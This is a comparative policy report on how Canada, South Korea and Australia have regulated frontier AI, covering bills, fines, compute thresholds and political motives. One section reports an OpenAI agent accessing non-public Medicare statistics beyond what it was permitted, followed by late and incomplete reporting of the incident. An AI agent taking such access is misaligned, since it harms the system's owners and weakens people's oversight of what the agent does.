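The Canadian government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT, as part of a larger privacy bill. According to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, the act would have required companies to assess whether their AI systems were "high-impact". A company with a high-impact system would have had to reduce the risks of harm and biased output, publish a plain description of the system, and tell the minister if the system caused material harm. The minister could have ordered an audit, or ordered the company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Fines for breaking the main duties could have reached C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

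The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so members of Parliament had to judge the duties without knowing which companies they would apply to. It also had no provisions specific to weapons or loss of control.

In November 2023 the minister responsible, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that covered general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) sets them out beside the original text. Before releasing such a system, a developer would have had to assess the harm from any foreseeable use, test its safeguards, build in features for human oversight and have a qualified outsider check its compliance. If the system caused serious harm, the company running it would have had to stop it until better safeguards were in place. The amendments contained no computing threshold, so a small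 developer would have needed the same outside assessment as OpenAI. They would probably not have covered an accident during an internal test, because they applied to systems that companies made available or used in trade.

The House of Commons approved the bill in principle by 205 votes to 109 in April 2023, and a committee then held 34 meetings on it, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022). The committee had not finished when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, who was about to resign, ended the session on 6 January 2025, so the bill died without being voted down. Rivalry with other countries had little to do with the timing. The government had delayed its AI rules by tying them to a second complicated subject, as British ministers did with frontier AI and copyright.

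### "Light, right, and tight"

Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister in May 2025. Solomon soon suggested that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Solomon says new federal AI strategy will track impact on jobs*). He also promised rules that were "light, right, and tight", and later complained that people had noticed only the first word. He explained in BetaKit's *Canada’s AI regulation will be “airtight” on bias, racism, and hate* that rules would be light where innovation needed room and tight on bias, racism and hate, but neither category included catastrophic risk. In March 2026 he told technology companies in Calgary that his job was partly "to get out of the way when we need to". At the time, Canada had only a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, according to Global News' *Federal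 government looking to support Canada’s AI industry* (2026).

The government did propose new laws that June, described in CityNews' *Here’s what you need to know about Ottawa’s new policies* (2026). Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", including by having a plan for users who talk about suicide or violence. Bill C-36 would update privacy law and make companies disclose when they use automated systems for important decisions about people. A new regulator would enforce both, and the worst privacy offences would carry fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue. Setting up the regulator should take about 18 months after the legislation passes, according to Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*.

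Those bills address real harms, but a privacy law can do little about a model that escapes its developer's control. Solomon still pointed to a privacy law in September when he responded to Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic. He said that such warnings weren't new and that technical solutions and work with other countries would also help (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears*). *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that two weeks later he said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety. By November he was voicing concern about the "frontier of AI", but when he named his priorities, he mentioned Canadians' safety in general and then children, privacy and data (quoted in Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*).

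### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, weeks after the president's failed attempt to impose martial law, so a political crisis doesn't always stop an AI bill. The law took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to "high-performance" AI, defined partly by the amount of computing used in training. The government's decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, which is the same as California's and ten times the EU's. Developers of systems above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and be able to detect and respond to safety incidents.

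Officials called these duties a world first, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, but the EU's duties for the most capable models had applied since August 2025 and California's since 1 January. Officials also believed that no model in Korea or abroad yet met the criteria. They may have had little evidence for this, because developers rarely publish how much computing they use.

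A developer that crosses the threshold faces only light penalties. For at least a year the government will offer advice instead of investigating or fining anyone, and it may extend this grace period. After that, officials will normally order a company to correct a violation and fine it only if it ignores the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. A foreign AI company with worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won must appoint a representative in Korea, and for a company of that size the maximum fine is 0.003% of annual revenue. The representative may be more useful than the fine, because it gives regulators someone in the country to deal with. OpenAI and Google both have to appoint one, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026).

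Much of the act deals with more familiar problems. It requires companies to label AI-generated content, a response to public anger over deepfakes. *Could you be fined for AI content?* (Cho, 2026) reports that police recorded 3,411 online sexual crimes in a year-long crackdown, and more than a third involved deepfakes. The act also requires companies to take extra care with "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and lending.

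The act also promotes the industry. CoinGeek's *South Korea’s AI Act comes into force with safety measures* (2026) quotes a translation that lists "strengthening national competitiveness" among the act's purposes. The act supports research, data centres, start-ups and expansion abroad. The science ministry, which applies the rules, told reporters that the law was mainly meant to help the industry grow. Legislators have kept to that aim, and since July public bodies have had to give priority consideration to AI products and services, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026).

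Start-ups still complained. South Korea's Startup Alliance surveyed 101 of them and found that 98% had no system for complying. "Why do we have to be the first to do this?" asked its co-head, Lim Jung-wook. Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, agrees, arguing that a country that moves first can't learn from others' mistakes. He also points out that the ministry may take up to 60 days to decide whether a product counts as high-impact. The start-ups' complaint is fair for the high-impact rules but not for the frontier duties, since hardly any start-up could afford to train a model above the threshold.

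Deputy minister Kim Kyeong-man defended the law as a foundation for further discussion, not a finished product. Collingridge's advice to keep early rules easy to correct supports him. A mild law also gives officials practice before they need it, but they won't get much in a year without investigations.

### Australia drops its guardrails

In September 2024 Australia's Labor government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing, human oversight and record keeping. The guardrails would also have applied to the most capable general-purpose models. Five months later ministers were still consulting on what counted as high risk and how to legislate, according to Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations* (2025). In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, recommended putting the guardrails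 on hold. It estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over a decade.

Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 abandoned proposed binding rules on AI. The government would instead rely on existing laws, set up an AI Safety Institute and encourage investment in data centres. Australia had no frontier developer or lead in AI to protect, but the hope of economic growth was enough to stop the binding rules.

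Australian ministers had begun to change their minds about AI regulation before the government knew about the Medicare breach. In July 2026 they created an Office of AI to oversee national standards. According to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), the government was already talking more about regulation and preparing AI laws to start in 2027.

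### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting information on Australian health spending accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The company discovered the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). That was 84 days after the breach, whereas Australian companies have 72 hours to report a ransomware payment.

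HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI sent its notice of the incident to a low-level public email inbox. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman about a week earlier, before the government had any formal notice. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said incident reports should be prompt, complete and sent to the right people, and that OpenAI's met none of these requirements. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* relays his remarks from the Australian broadcaster ABC.

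Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that Australia "would prosecute humans who did such hacking". But the police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and HeadTopics says the agent broke no current law. Existing law was of little help because hacking offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI says it did not intend any hacking.

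OpenAI and Anthropic told Parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that the decision was currently up to them. In November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted every recommendation of a rapid review of the breach, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Under the plan, described in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, frontier developers that want to operate in Australia would have to:

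- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- allow independent evaluation;
- quickly disclose incidents in which a model misbehaves.

A new safety regulator could impose "significant penalties", and officials will consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious harm by a model. Companies that report on time should get some protection from penalties. This is sensible, because a developer that expects a fine for every report has a reason not to file one. The rules would also cover development, which is an improvement on laws that apply only after a model's release, though Australia may struggle to check what happens in a Californian laboratory.

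The Australian government has changed course since December 2025. The breach is only part of the reason, because ministers were already planning a law. The review gave them proposals for a reporting duty and perhaps a new crime, and an argument for a dedicated regulator, but it did not speed up the bill. In September they planned to introduce it by the end of the year, but by November they were promising it for 2027. Until it passes, frontier developers have no new duty in Australia.

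### Growth, Washington and harm at home

Like Britain and the EU, all three countries want AI investment, which helps explain their caution about regulation but not the differences between them. Canada has signed AI agreements with partners including Germany, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to Global News' *In his first year as AI minister, what has Evan Solomon accomplished?*. Solomon, the AI minister, argues in BetaKit's *Q&A* for Canadian alternatives to American technology.

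Fear of American retaliation might explain more. Canada sends most of its exports to the United States, and in June 2025 it dropped a tax on digital services after Trump broke off trade talks over it. That November, South Korea promised the United States that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies. Australia, which sells much less to the United States, has kept teenagers off social media despite American anger and refused AI companies an exemption from copyright law. Henry Fraser, a law researcher quoted by TimesLIVE, thinks the Australian government either doesn't expect a backlash or has decided that voters' concerns matter more.

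Fear of American retaliation is consistent with how lightly Canada and South Korea regulate frontier models, but no minister in either country has publicly given it as the reason. South Korea's act passed before Trump returned to office, so his threats can't explain its low fines, though they may have influenced the grace period. Canada is now proposing a social media ban for children, which suggests it isn't too afraid to regulate American companies.

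Each government's proposals seem to have depended more on the harm its residents had already seen. Korea's law requires labels on deepfakes, and Canada's bills deal with children, privacy and chatbots that talk to suicidal users. Australia turned to escaped agents after one got into Medicare. Albanese called the breach minor, but the government was the victim, and Medicare covers nearly every Australian. If a similar agent had entered a Canadian health system, Solomon might now be proposing a frontier law, but one Australian incident isn't enough evidence to establish that.

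These cases show that governments can avoid or weaken frontier rules even without a lead to defend, which does not mean that rivalry is unimportant in Washington or Beijing. The comparison is also imperfect because countries outside the race have less to lose from regulating and less to gain. Australia, for example, has no frontier developer to restrain, so most of the danger would remain whatever it did. All three countries are also rich democracies allied with the United States, and poorer countries or American adversaries may behave differently.

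### What can a customer demand?

A country that relies on foreign models can still set conditions for selling them there. Australia has some extra bargaining power, because OpenAI and Anthropic are partners in large planned data centres that need government clearance. South Korea makes many of the memory chips that AI systems need, though restricting their sale would hurt its exporters. These countries can probably get developers to report incidents and name a local contact, because these are small burdens, especially for a developer that says it would welcome the duty.

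These three governments would find it much harder to delay a model's release, because the developer could release it in other countries instead. Even independent evaluation may need the US government's consent, as it did in Britain.

Developers could ignore one small market more easily than 20 with the same rule, so these countries would have more influence if they acted together. In September, Australia and more than 20 other countries backed a call from the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier models, but so far they have not agreed on a common rule.
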